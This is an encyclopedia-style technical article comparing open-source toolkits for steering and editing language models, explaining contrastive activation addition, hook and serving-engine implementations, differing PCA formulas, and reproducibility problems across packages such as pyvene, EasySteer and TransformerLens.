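# Open-source toolkits for comparing steering and editing methods in language models

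## What steering and editing toolkits are, and why they were built

Steering and editing toolkits are software packages, nearly all of them open-source Python libraries, for changing the behaviour of a trained language model. Steering changes the numbers a model computes while it runs, and knowledge editing changes the numbers stored inside it. Researchers have published many methods of both kinds since the early 2020s, and a toolkit puts several of them behind one interface so that users can compare their results on the same model.

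A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, up through the stack, and each layer adds to it. This running total is the residual stream. Its values are activations, which the model computes for each input and then discards. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same across inputs.

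Steering relies on the finding that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that this need not hold for every concept, layer or model. It is enough that adding a vector at some point has a predictable effect on the output. If *h* is the residual stream at a given layer and token, and *v* is the steering vector, steering replaces *h* with

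*h* + α*v*

where α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

To find *v*, researchers commonly use contrastive pairs, two texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever the merits of what they say. They took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer and one that was not. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and recorded the residual stream at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference over *n* such pairs:

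*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(question, sycophantic letter) − *a*(question, other letter)]

where *a* stands for the activations at the chosen layer. The two texts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so most of what the activations hold about topic and wording cancels out. The method is called contrastive activation addition, or CAA. In the paper's best-known example a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the vector added, Llama 2, a model from Meta, calls this "a great idea". With the vector subtracted, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions the sugar, calories and fat.

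### Four ways to make a model less sycophantic

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop flattering its users. Prompting and fine-tuning are the ordinary tools, and steering and editing are the alternatives:

- Prompting changes the input. The developer puts an instruction in front of every conversation, telling the model to disagree when the user is wrong.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. The developer collects questions with frank answers and trains the model until it favours answers like them.
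- Steering changes the activations. The developer computes a sycophancy vector and subtracts it from the residual stream while the model writes its reply.
- Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. The developer can correct one claim that the model gets wrong, and the next claim needs an edit of its own.

Editing is poorly suited to this job because sycophancy is a trait and editing methods target facts. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit by a prompt and a target answer, such as a prompt asking who the US president is and the target "Joe Biden". A successful edit produces the new answer for that prompt and for rewordings of it, and leaves the answers to unrelated questions unchanged. ROME, the editing method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), is even narrower because it edits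 one fact at a time, in one direction. Editing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and the same fact with the Space Needle as the subject therefore takes two edits.

Panickssery and colleagues tested the other approaches on sycophancy, and the effects were modest. On 50 held-out multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63. A system prompt against sycophancy lowered this to 0.60, subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.55. Adding the vector should have raised the probability but instead lowered it to 0.60. The same procedure moved corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, from 0.45 to 0.83, so sycophancy seems harder to steer. They tested fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model and found that training on multiple-choice questions about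 sycophancy did not carry over to open-ended ones, whereas steering did.

Prompts are much easier to write, but Ostermann and colleagues point out that they are sensitive to phrasing, that full fine-tuning is expensive and can damage other abilities, and that steering is easy to undo. Steering also has an adjustable strength, α, which a prompt lacks. Even so, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that prompting outperformed every other method they tested. Such comparisons were hard to make before shared code existed.

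### One repository per paper

In the early years, a new steering method usually came with its own code. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) released a repository for the methods in *Representation Engineering*. Panickssery and colleagues released another, with their own modifications to Llama 2 for saving and altering activations. Anyone comparing two such papers had to reconcile two model wrappers, two sets of prompts and two scoring methods.

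The biggest problem was probably that teams scored their results with measures that can't be converted into one another. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the measures in use. One team steered a model towards the subject of weddings and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" in its output. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability of an answer letter. Another team used the difference between two letters' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

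The choice of test can also change whether steering appears to work. Pres and colleagues used CAA to make Llama 2 more corrigible and then asked it to authorise a change to its programming. The model authorised the change when the question offered options A and B, which would have counted as a success had this been the only test. When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its speech without proper authorisation.

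Missing details made matters worse. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark covering five steering methods, reports that for each method, some of the original papers or codebases left operational details open. Implementing the methods therefore required "reasonable design choices", such as where in the model one method applies its vector, and the paper acknowledges that other choices were possible.

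Toolkit developers describe similar problems. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that knowledge editing had "no standard implementation framework". In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) called existing libraries "often project-based" and "hard to maintain and share". In *EasyEdit2*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that steering methods "remain fragmented and require custom implementations". In *AI Steerability 360*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) wrote that each method has its own semantics and requirements, "making direct comparison difficult".

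These remarks come from papers announcing a remedy, so they may be somewhat overstated. The admission in *SteeringSafety* is better evidence because it counts against the benchmark's own results. The complaint has also persisted after several remedies appeared, and the toolkits are now somewhat scattered, as the methods were. Miehling and colleagues list ten existing tools for working with activations and still find no controlled, consistent way to compare methods.

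### Libraries, toolkits and harnesses

The word "toolkit" covers software with quite different jobs. An intervention library reads and changes activations, and leaves the choice of method and test to the user. The main example is Stanford's pyvene, which attaches hooks (functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model produces output). *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers something similar for vLLM, a widely used engine for serving models efficiently.

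A steering toolkit provides ready-made methods through one interface. EasyEdit2 and AI Steerability 360 are both examples. Miehling and colleagues use "steering" more broadly than most in AI Steerability 360, including prompting, weight changes and control of decoding. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) is built around steering vectors and includes a sycophancy dataset. Siddique and colleagues name two earlier packages, repeng and steering-vectors, which automate vector construction but lack datasets, scoring and visualisation. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is built on vLLM and prioritises speed. EasyEdit is the equivalent toolkit for knowledge editing.

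A benchmark harness fixes which data the compared methods learn from, how to score their outputs, and how to tune each method before the test. AxBench is the best known. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests whether steering stays reliable when one setting is used for every scenario. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, which evaluates 23 methods on 15 metrics, most of them for side effects. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) standardises only the data, on the grounds that even the shared benchmarks still rely on synthetic or hand-picked examples.

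| Date | Project | Maker | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | EasyEdit | Wang and colleagues, Zhejiang University | Editing toolkit | Run and score knowledge-editing methods |
| March 2024 | pyvene | Wu and colleagues, Stanford | Intervention library | Read and change activations in PyTorch models |
| January 2025 | AxBench | Wu and colleagues, Stanford | Benchmark harness | Compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning |
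| April 2025 | EasyEdit2 | Xu and colleagues, Zhejiang University | Steering toolkit | Generate, apply and merge steering vectors |
| May 2025 | Dialz | Siddique and colleagues, Cardiff University | Steering toolkit | Build, apply and visualise steering vectors |
| September 2025 | EasySteer | Xu and colleagues, Zhejiang University | Steering toolkit | Steer at high speed on vLLM |
| March 2026 | AI Steerability 360 | Miehling and colleagues, IBM | Steering toolkit | Combine and compare controls on prompts, weights, activations and decoding |
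| July 2026 | RepBench | Li and colleagues, Shopee | Benchmark data | Supply common data for computing vectors |
| October 2026 | SteerScope | Yang and colleagues, Peking University | Benchmark harness | Measure side effects alongside efficacy |
| November 2026 | vLLM Hook, version 1 | Ko and colleagues, IBM | Intervention library | Read and change activations in models served on vLLM |

These categories overlap. AI Steerability 360 includes benchmarking classes, and EasyEdit2 has an evaluation module modelled on AxBench. The packages also build on one another. AxBench uses pyvene to carry out its interventions, so its steering scores depend on the code of both. Anyone trying to explain why two scores differ may have to look through the code of several packages.

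### Three senses of "reproducible"

Makers of toolkits often offer reproducibility as a benefit. Xu and colleagues say it of EasyEdit2's configuration files, and Siddique and colleagues suggest that researchers can use Dialz's datasets to replicate earlier results. The word can mean at least three things:

- Rerunning the same code on the same data gives the same numbers.
- Somebody who writes the method again independently gets the same numbers.
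- The conclusion survives reasonable changes of setting, such as another layer, dataset, model or judge.

It is safer to spell these out than to rely on labels, because different sources use the labels differently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, calls work with reimplemented code "robust" and reserves "replicable" for work on new data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" for what a team tests when it writes its own code. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results hold up, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication", as it explained in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*.

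*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) sets out a scale of reproducibility based on how closely results must agree. The same implementation and data must give exactly the same results, and a new implementation on the same data must give almost the same results. If both the implementation and the data are new, only the findings need to agree.

Shared code makes experiments easier to rerun, but its effect on independent reimplementation is less obvious and could even be negative. If ten papers call the same CAA function, a mistake in it would affect all ten, so their agreement isn't evidence that the function is correct.

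The sycophancy experiment shows how easily the senses can be confused. Miehling and colleagues reimplemented CAA in AI Steerability 360 and tried to mirror the original demonstration on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. But they steered at layer 15 with a strength of −10, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 and −2 in the dessert example. The sample answer in the Miehling paper becomes less deferential, which is some evidence that the effect holds at other settings, but it doesn't show whether the new code reproduces the original numbers.

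Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the third sense. They repeated CAA with the same model, formula, amount of data and final test, and changed only the examples used to compute the vector. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the new vector still pushed the model's answers in both directions, but its effect was 78% as large as the original.

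## How toolkits read and change activations

A model normally runs from input to output in one forward pass and returns only the result. To steer it, a toolkit has to interrupt that pass. The toolkit must copy the residual stream *h* at a chosen layer to compute a steering vector *v*, and later replace *h* with *h* + α*v* at that layer before the next layer runs.

Toolkits read and change activations mainly by replacing layers with modified versions, attaching functions to the existing layers, or building the change into the engine that serves the model. All three methods do the same arithmetic, but they differ a lot in speed and in how they can fail.

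### Wrappers and hooks

The early research code used wrappers, which are new layers with the old ones inside them. A wrapper runs the old layer, saves its output and adds a steering vector if the user has set one. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* builds one in about a dozen lines of PyTorch, the Python library that most open models use. The code runs a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the second set of activations from the first, and adds the resulting vector while the model continues the sentence "I think dogs are". In the tutorial's illustration, the steered model calls dogs "the absolute best", and it calls them "icky" when the vector's sign is reversed.

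Zou et al. and Panickssery et al. both used wrappers in their official code, according to Steering Vectors, the documentation for the steering-vectors library. The library's developers object that every model and every type of layer needs its own wrapper, and that wrapping changes the model's architecture, which can surprise anyone who uses the model afterwards. In the tutorial's version, for example, the original layer moves into an attribute called "module", so other code can no longer find the layer's attention block in the usual place.

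Hooks avoid both problems. After the chosen part of the model runs, PyTorch passes its input and output to the hook, and if the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. Steering then takes one line of code, which returns the output plus the vector. The steering-vectors library works this way. Its package page lists GPT, LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral and Pythia among the models it can steer. All of these come from Hugging Face, whose transformers library supplies the standard code for most open models.

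The main nuisance is that a hook stays attached until somebody removes it. The tutorial, for example, steers with a vector and then with its negative. If the user forgets to remove the first hook before attaching the second, the two vectors cancel and steering appears to have no effect, with no error message to explain why. Some libraries, such as baukit, guard against this by having the user open a block of code for the intervention and removing the hook when the block ends.

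Hooks also depend on details of the model code that its maintainers can change. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that Hugging Face models use different names for their layers, with GPT-2 keeping them under "transformer.h" and Llama under "model.layers". A wrong name raises an error, but a change in version 4.54 of transformers caused more trouble because it raised none. Before that version, Qwen and Llama layers returned a tuple (a sequence of items), and from then on they returned the activations directly. Hook code often takes item 0 of a layer's output, which in the old format was the activations for the whole batch of texts and in the new format is the activations for the first text alone.

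Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The nnterp library, which gives layers the same names across models, runs checks whenever it loads a model, including one that confirms interventions affect the output. These checks caught the problem on the first day. Even so, two teams that use the same steering toolkit with different versions of transformers may be running different interventions, so a paper needs to give the version numbers of both the toolkit and transformers.

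### pyvene: an intervention as a file

pyvene also relies on hooks, but its users don't have to write them. Wu and colleagues wanted interventions that researchers could pass to one another, and earlier libraries expressed each intervention as code to run on the spot. In pyvene, an intervention is a set of named values in a Python dictionary. The steps are as follows:

1. The user writes a configuration. It names a layer, a component of that layer and a type of intervention. One example in the paper picks layer 0, the output of its MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and an intervention that overwrites values.
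2. pyvene combines the configuration with an ordinary PyTorch model. The result is an "intervenable model", which is the original model with hooks attached.
3. The user runs this model on a base input, such as "The capital of Spain is", and gives the token position to change. The user can also pick out single dimensions of the vector at that position. The new values are either constants or activations from another text, the source input.
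4. Getter hooks save activations, and setter hooks overwrite them.
5. The user saves the intervenable model to disk or uploads it to Hugging Face, where other people can load it.

The paper shows why a configuration file is safer than a prose description. One passage calls position 3 the "3rd token", but in another, position 3 of "The capital of Italy is" is the fourth token, "Italy", because Python counts from zero. Someone who rebuilt the first experiment from the prose could easily change the wrong token, an error that loading the configuration would avoid.

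The simplest use of these tools is to swap activations between runs, which researchers call an interchange intervention or activation patching. pyvene runs the source prompt, "The capital of Italy is", and a getter hook saves the activations at a chosen place. It then runs the base prompt, "The capital of Spain is", and a setter hook writes the saved activations into the same place. If the answer moves towards Rome, those activations carried information about the country. A swap can also combine activations from several sources. Wu and colleagues took the activations at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and those at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and put both into the run about Spain's capital. "Italian" then appeared among the model's five most likely next words.

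Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it. The paper's opening example uses TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. At every step of the story, pyvene adds the model's own vector for the word "happy" or "sad" to the MLP output of every layer, with a strength of 0.3. Getting this vector doesn't require contrastive pairs, but a CAA vector would be added the same way.

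Interventions can also have parameters that a user trains while the model's own weights stay fixed. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for a direction that carries one piece of information. Suppose the aim is to find where layer 8 of GPT-2 represents a country for the purpose of naming its capital:

- The user starts with an arbitrary direction in the layer's activations.
- pyvene swaps only the part of the activations that lies along this direction, from the Italy sentence into the Spain sentence.
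- The user measures how far the output is from "Rome" and adjusts the direction to reduce the error.
- After many repetitions, the direction should be one that changes the capital when swapped.

Wu and colleagues showed that information can be read from a model's activations in places where the model doesn't use it. They gave Pythia-6.9B sentences such as "Sarah walked because she" and looked for the gender of the name. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but a trained intervention on the activations worked at far fewer of them. A toolkit that only reads activations could therefore lead researchers to steer in many places where steering would do little.

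Plain hooks are also limited in recurrent models. A transformer layer processes all the tokens of a prompt in one call, so its hook runs once and can access any position. A recurrent network calls the same cell at each time step, so a hook on that cell runs repeatedly, and a plain hook has no way to distinguish one step from another. pyvene counts the steps for each hook and acts only at the step the user specified. Earlier hook-based libraries didn't supply such a counter, but a user could write one by hand, so Wu and colleagues' claim that all those libraries failed on recurrent models is a little strong.

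This flexibility makes pyvene slower, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In 2024 they listed training across several GPUs as future work.

### Replicating the causal tracing figure

Wu and colleagues tested the library by reproducing the best-known figure from the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The figure shows results from causal tracing, a procedure for finding the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, recalls a fact.

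The prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the correct continuation is "Seattle". pyvene first adds random noise to the model's input vectors for the four tokens of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. It then runs the noisy prompt again with the clean activations restored at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the activations there matter for recalling the fact. The code repeats this for each of the seven tokens at each of the 48 layers, restoring the output of the whole layer, the MLP or the attention block in separate runs, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. For the MLP and attention block, it restores a window of about ten neighbouring layers at a time.

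The main experiment took about 20 lines of code, plus a short function to write the configurations. Wu and colleagues say the result "fully reproduces" the original figure, including the early and late sites where restoring activations helps most.

This is good evidence that pyvene's swap and noise interventions work, because it is an independent reimplementation of someone else's method. But the paper compares two heat maps of one sentence and does not measure how closely they agree. An error that shifted every probability slightly, or moved the window by a layer, would be hard to see. The test also involves no steering vector, so it provides little evidence about whether two toolkits would produce the same steered text.

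### TransformerLens and its altered weights

A vector computed in one library may not mean the same thing in another, even when both load the same model. The clearest case is TransformerLens, a popular library for studying how language models work internally. For years it rebuilt each model in its own code, added hook points throughout, and loaded the original weights into the copy. Its developers call any divergence from the Hugging Face code "a latent source of bugs" in their guide to version 3.

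The old loader also altered the weights by default, to make them easier to interpret. The formulas in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for that loader, make it possible to work out what this does to a steering vector. Each part of GPT-2 that reads the residual stream first puts it through a step called LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(*x*) = *w* ⊙ (*x* − mean(*x*)) / σ(*x*) + *b*

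Here σ is the standard deviation, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The step subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream has no effect on the model's output. TransformerLens removes this useless component from all the weights that write to the stream. If *h* is the residual stream in the Hugging Face model, TransformerLens has

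*h*′ = *h* − mean(*h*)**1**

where **1** is a vector of ones. A CAA vector is an average of differences between activations, so it changes in the same way, from *v* to *v*′ = *v* − mean(*v*)**1**.

In a LayerNorm model, the vector still works even though the activations differ. Adding *v* or *v*′ to the residual stream gives the same output because the next LayerNorm removes the difference. The outputs can differ, however, when a toolkit rescales vectors to a standard length before multiplying by α. *v*′ is never longer than *v* and is usually a bit shorter, so rescaling multiplies it by a larger factor and the same α has a stronger effect. The difference is probably small in most cases, since the lost component is one dimension out of a thousand or more.

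A steering vector taken just after the normalisation in TransformerLens can't be used unchanged in the Hugging Face model. TransformerLens moves *w* and *b* out of LayerNorm and into the next set of weights, which is called folding. The activations at that point therefore lack the factor *w*, so the vector must first be multiplied by *w*, entry by entry. The same applies to RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring isn't harmless as it is with LayerNorm, and according to the reference page, users should turn off the centring that accompanies folding.

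The old loader's default start token may matter more than any of this. Unless told otherwise, the loader puts this special token before the text, because attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. If another toolkit leaves the token out, the two run the model on different inputs, and no later step corrects the difference. *Implementing activation steering* reports difficulty reproducing a model's original hidden states in TransformerLens and attributes it to the number of parameters to set.

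Version 3 of TransformerLens wraps the Hugging Face model instead of copying it. According to the project page, logits and activations now match Hugging Face's by default, and users can restore the old behaviour by switching on a compatibility mode. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends leaving the mode off when logits have to match, and warns that the only way to get the raw weights back is to reload the model. Because the default weights differ between versions, anyone who shares a vector should record the version and loading options with it.

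### Steering inside a serving engine

Hooks on a Hugging Face model are fine for a few hundred prompts. But benchmarks can require many thousands of long answers, and most people would rather generate those with a serving engine such as vLLM. These engines are fast because they make assumptions about the forward pass that hooks tend to break. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes two of these assumptions.

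The first is continuous batching. The engine forms a new batch at every forward pass, mixing tokens from prompts it is still processing with tokens from answers it is already generating. It puts them all in one table with a row per token, whereas Hugging Face models use a three-dimensional array with separate dimensions for texts and tokens. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a vLLM hook that gets the last token by reading the table's last row. This works for one prompt at a time. When the batch contains several requests, the last row belongs to only one of them, so steering code has to track which rows belong to which request.

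The other is the CUDA graph. Normally the CPU launches each GPU operation separately, which takes time. With a CUDA graph, an engine can record the whole sequence once and replay it without the CPU launching each operation again. A PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so the recording doesn't include it. vLLM users who want ordinary hooks must switch to eager mode, which is slower because it launches every operation separately.

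EasySteer adds steering to vLLM by wrapping a model's layers as the engine loads them. Xu and colleagues keep a registry of the class names that different models use for their layers, and EasySteer wraps each layer whose class name matches, so nobody has to edit the model's own code. After a layer runs, the wrapper extracts the activations from whatever format the layer returned, applies the steering method and puts the result back in that format. This removes most of the manual work from the older wrapper approach, although a new architecture still needs an entry in the registry.

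The rest of EasySteer handles requests, each of which can have its own vectors, layers and strengths. Xu and colleagues also extended the information vLLM passes during a forward pass, so that a vector can be applied to just the prompt, the answer or particular tokens. In one example, three vectors are applied at layer 20 whenever a reasoning model writes a blank line between steps. Another setting controls what happens when several vectors apply to the same token. Users can add new steering methods through a common interface without changing the engine.

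vLLM Hook leaves more of the engine alone. A user works out what to change on an ordinary copy of the model and writes a configuration file with the method, strength, layers and location of the vector. The plug-in then applies it in vLLM. Since version 1, Ko and colleagues have built steering into the CUDA graphs by default, and ordinary hooks remain available in eager mode. The configuration makes the intervention easy to share, much as in pyvene. But the vector comes from one implementation and goes into another, so the two have to agree on layer numbering and on where in the layer the vector belongs.

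### EasySteer's speed test

Xu and colleagues compared the speed of EasySteer with that of three other packages: EasyEdit2, repeng and pyreft, a library for training interventions. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The model answered mathematics questions in up to 2,048 tokens, and each package steered all 28 layers at every token. The speeds below are in tokens per second.

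| Package | One input at a time | In batches | Gain from batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 63.6 | 4,308 | 68× |
| EasySteer | 45.1 | 3,619 | 80× |
| pyreft | 27.9 | 653 | 23× |
| repeng | 34.7 | 317 | 9× |
| EasyEdit2 | 33.9 | not supported | – |

EasySteer was 5.5 times as fast as pyreft and 11.4 times as fast as repeng when processing inputs in batches, but only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast with one input at a time. Most of the advantage therefore comes from how well vLLM handles many requests at once, and little from adding vectors faster. Memory also contributed, since repeng could fit only 64 inputs in a batch, while pyreft and EasySteer could fit 256. A researcher trying prompts one by one would hardly notice the difference, but a benchmark with thousands of answers could finish in an hour instead of most of a day.

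The paper's conclusion gives a larger speedup, of 10.8 to 22.3 times. If pyreft and repeng ran at the same speeds as before, EasySteer would run at about 7,050 tokens per second, well above the table's figure for vLLM without steering. The two sets of figures must come from different set-ups, probably different versions of the software.

The slowdown from steering itself is harder to determine. In the table, steering every layer slows vLLM by 16% in batches and 29% on single inputs. But EasySteer's sample code runs vLLM in eager mode, which disables CUDA graphs, and the description of the test doesn't specify whether the unsteered baseline also ran in that mode. If it did, the measured slowdown leaves out the speed lost by disabling CUDA graphs.

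Blum and colleagues used a stricter baseline, vLLM with CUDA graphs on. They steered a single layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and measured the average delay between tokens. It rose by 154% in NNsight, a library for reading and changing activations, and by 443% in TransformerLens. EasySteer's general mode did similarly badly. Blum and colleagues are promoting a competing system, OrigaMI, which added 1.2%. But they reported that EasySteer's newer CUDA-graph mode has overheads about as low as OrigaMI's. That mode covers only simple steering with one vector. More complex interventions use a slower mode, which reduces throughput by up to 39%.

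EasySteer's test used only vectors of zeros. Adding zeros doesn't change the activations, so the packages should generate the same number of tokens, which makes the timing fair. But the test can't show whether the packages steer equally well, because a package that applied its vector at the wrong layer, or to the wrong request in a batch, would have got the same score. Checking for such errors would require running one non-zero vector through each package on the same prompts and comparing the outputs.

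## How toolkits compute a steering vector

A toolkit collects raw activations through hooks or a serving engine, often hundreds of vectors with thousands of numbers each, and reduces them to one steering vector *v*. CAA averages differences, but most toolkits offer other formulas too. Toolkits also differ in which tokens they take the activations from.

Both choices can change the result a great deal, and a method's name doesn't reliably indicate either one. Two packages that offer "PCA" can return orthogonal vectors from the same data.

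### The formulas

Suppose a user has *n* contrastive pairs. For pair *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the activations for the text that shows the behaviour, *q*ᵢ the activations for the text that doesn't, and *d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ the difference. CAA's average difference, also called the difference in means, is then:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ *d*ᵢ

This equals the average of the *p*ᵢ minus the average of the *q*ᵢ, so it also works on two sets of unpaired texts. It is the default in the steering-vectors library, according to the *Advanced usage* page of the library's documentation.

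Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason to prefer the mean difference. Of all the fixed vectors that could be added to every *q*ᵢ, it brings them closest to their corresponding *p*ᵢ in average squared distance, because an average always minimises squared distance. But users want to change the model's text, and the vector that brings the activations closest together may not be the one that changes the text most.

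Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which a set of points varies most. For points *x*ᵢ with average *x̄*, it finds the vector *w* of length 1 that maximises

Σ (*w* · (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*))²

PCA can be fitted to pair differences, the activations themselves or something else, which is a common source of confusion. PCA also does not determine the vector's sign, since *w* and −*w* fit equally well, although one strengthens the behaviour and the other weakens it. In EasySteer, Xu and colleagues choose the sign by comparing the average projections of the positive and negative activations onto *w*. If the positive average is lower, the code flips the vector.

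Linear artificial tomography (LAT) comes from Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering*. It applies PCA to differences between activations. AxBench's version draws the pairs at random and rescales each difference to length 1, so that a few very dissimilar texts can't dominate:

*v* = PCA of (*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) / ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two activations in a random pair. Siddique and colleagues say that the PCA in Dialz builds on LAT, but Dialz takes differences within contrastive pairs, and their formula does not rescale those differences.

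A linear probe learns to tell the two kinds of text apart. It gives each activation *h* a probability σ(*w* · *h*) of being positive, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* to minimise

−Σ [log σ(*w* · *p*ᵢ) + log(1 − σ(*w* · *q*ᵢ))]

and the toolkit uses the final *w* as the steering vector. Im and Li point out that the probe starts out close to the mean difference. If training begins at *w* = 0, the probe gives every text a probability of one half, and the first step moves *w* in the direction of ½ Σ *d*ᵢ. Later steps can take it a long way from there, especially with few examples, since a direction that separates two groups well isn't always the one that leads from one group to the other.

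Sparse autoencoders make it possible to skip the pairs altogether. An SAE turns an activation *h* into a long list of features *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *h* approximately as *W f*, where *W* is the decoder matrix. Column *k* of *W* is what feature *k* contributes to the rebuilt activation, so it can serve as a steering vector:

*v* = *W*[:, *k*]

EasySteer fetches these columns from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features. The user searches the feature descriptions in plain language and picks a number *k*. How well this works depends largely on which feature the user chooses.

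Finally, a toolkit can train the vector directly, by adjusting it until the steered model produces the desired answers. EasySteer includes this method and a more flexible one called LoReFT, which changes each activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself:

*h* → *h* + *R*ᵀ(*W h* + *b* − *R h*)

LoReFT learns the matrices *R* and *W* (a different *W* from the SAE's) and the vector *b*. *R* has only a few rows, so LoReFT alters activations in just a few directions. It has no single vector that a user could copy into another toolkit.

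The table shows which of these formulas some of the packages ship.

| Package | Formulas | What its PCA works on |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Mean difference, PCA, LAT, linear probe, SAE direction | Activations from positive examples only |
| EasySteer | Mean difference, two kinds of PCA, linear probe, SAE direction, trained vectors | Pairs centred on their midpoint, or pair differences |
| Dialz | PCA (default), mean difference | Pair differences |
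| steering-vectors | Mean difference (default), PCA, logistic regression | Pair differences in both directions |
| repeng | PCA (the "pca_diff" option) | Pair differences minus their mean |

The details of PCA and logistic regression (a kind of linear probe) in steering-vectors come from a comment in *train with library*, a script that uses the package.

### Four pairs and two answers

A small example shows how much the last column of the table matters. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. The first tracks the behaviour, and the second tracks something irrelevant, such as the topic. Four contrastive pairs give these differences:

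(3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2), (3, −2)

Every pair agrees that the behaviour adds 3 to the first number, while the topic varies and averages out. The mean difference is (3, 0), which is the right answer. PCA gives one of two directions, depending on how the code treats the mean:

| Version of PCA | Points it works on | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean not subtracted | The four differences | (1, 0) |
| Both directions | The four differences and their negatives | (1, 0) |
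| Mean subtracted | (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2), (0, −2) | (0, 1) |

Without subtraction, the squared values add up to 36 along the first axis and 10 along the second, so PCA picks the first. Including the negative of each difference makes the mean zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. But if the code subtracts the mean of the original four differences, it removes the 3 from each, leaving only the topic, which PCA then picks.

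EasySteer's sign rule can't fix this, because (0, 1) and (0, −1) both change the topic without changing the behaviour. The rule also can't choose between them, because the gap between the two average projections is the dot product of the mean difference and the direction, (3, 0) · (0, 1) = 0.

PCA usually includes subtracting the mean, and standard software does this automatically. In EasySteer, "center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its members. This leaves each difference at half its length in both directions, *d*ᵢ/2 and −*d*ᵢ/2, so the result is (1, 0). EasySteer's other version, "diff PCA", applies PCA to the differences themselves, and a standard routine would return (0, 1). For Dialz, Siddique and colleagues print a formula with no mean subtraction, which gives (1, 0), but someone who reimplemented it with an off-the-shelf PCA function would probably get (0, 1).

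AxBench's PCA uses only the positive examples. If the four negative texts all had activations of (0, 0), the four positive points would not change, so PCA would again find the topic. A low score for "PCA" in AxBench is therefore weak evidence of how well the PCA in other packages works.

The order of the texts within each pair also matters. If the code reverses any two of the four pairs, the first numbers average zero, and even PCA with the mean subtracted returns (1, 0). The random pairing in LAT has a similar effect because it puts the positive text first in some pairs and second in others. Reordering the data so that the positive text always comes first could therefore break a method that worked.

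The example is extreme because every pair shows the behaviour equally strongly. If the differences were (0, 1), (0, −1), (6, 2) and (6, −2) instead, the mean would still be (3, 0), but the pairs would vary more in the behaviour than in the topic, so PCA would find (1, 0) even after the subtraction. Real data are probably somewhere in between. This would explain how the problem can go unnoticed, since the code always returns a plausible vector that often works.

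### Corrections at IBM and repeng

IBM has had to correct how its *Activation Steering* library computes steering vectors. It released the library alongside a 2024 paper on making models refuse selected kinds of request. According to the library's change log, IBM fixed a bug listed as "PCA_centering" in July 2025. In August it added another version of PCA, "pca_pairwise", and made it the default. IBM told users to choose this version for "results closer to those reported in the paper" and corrected its online demonstrations to match.

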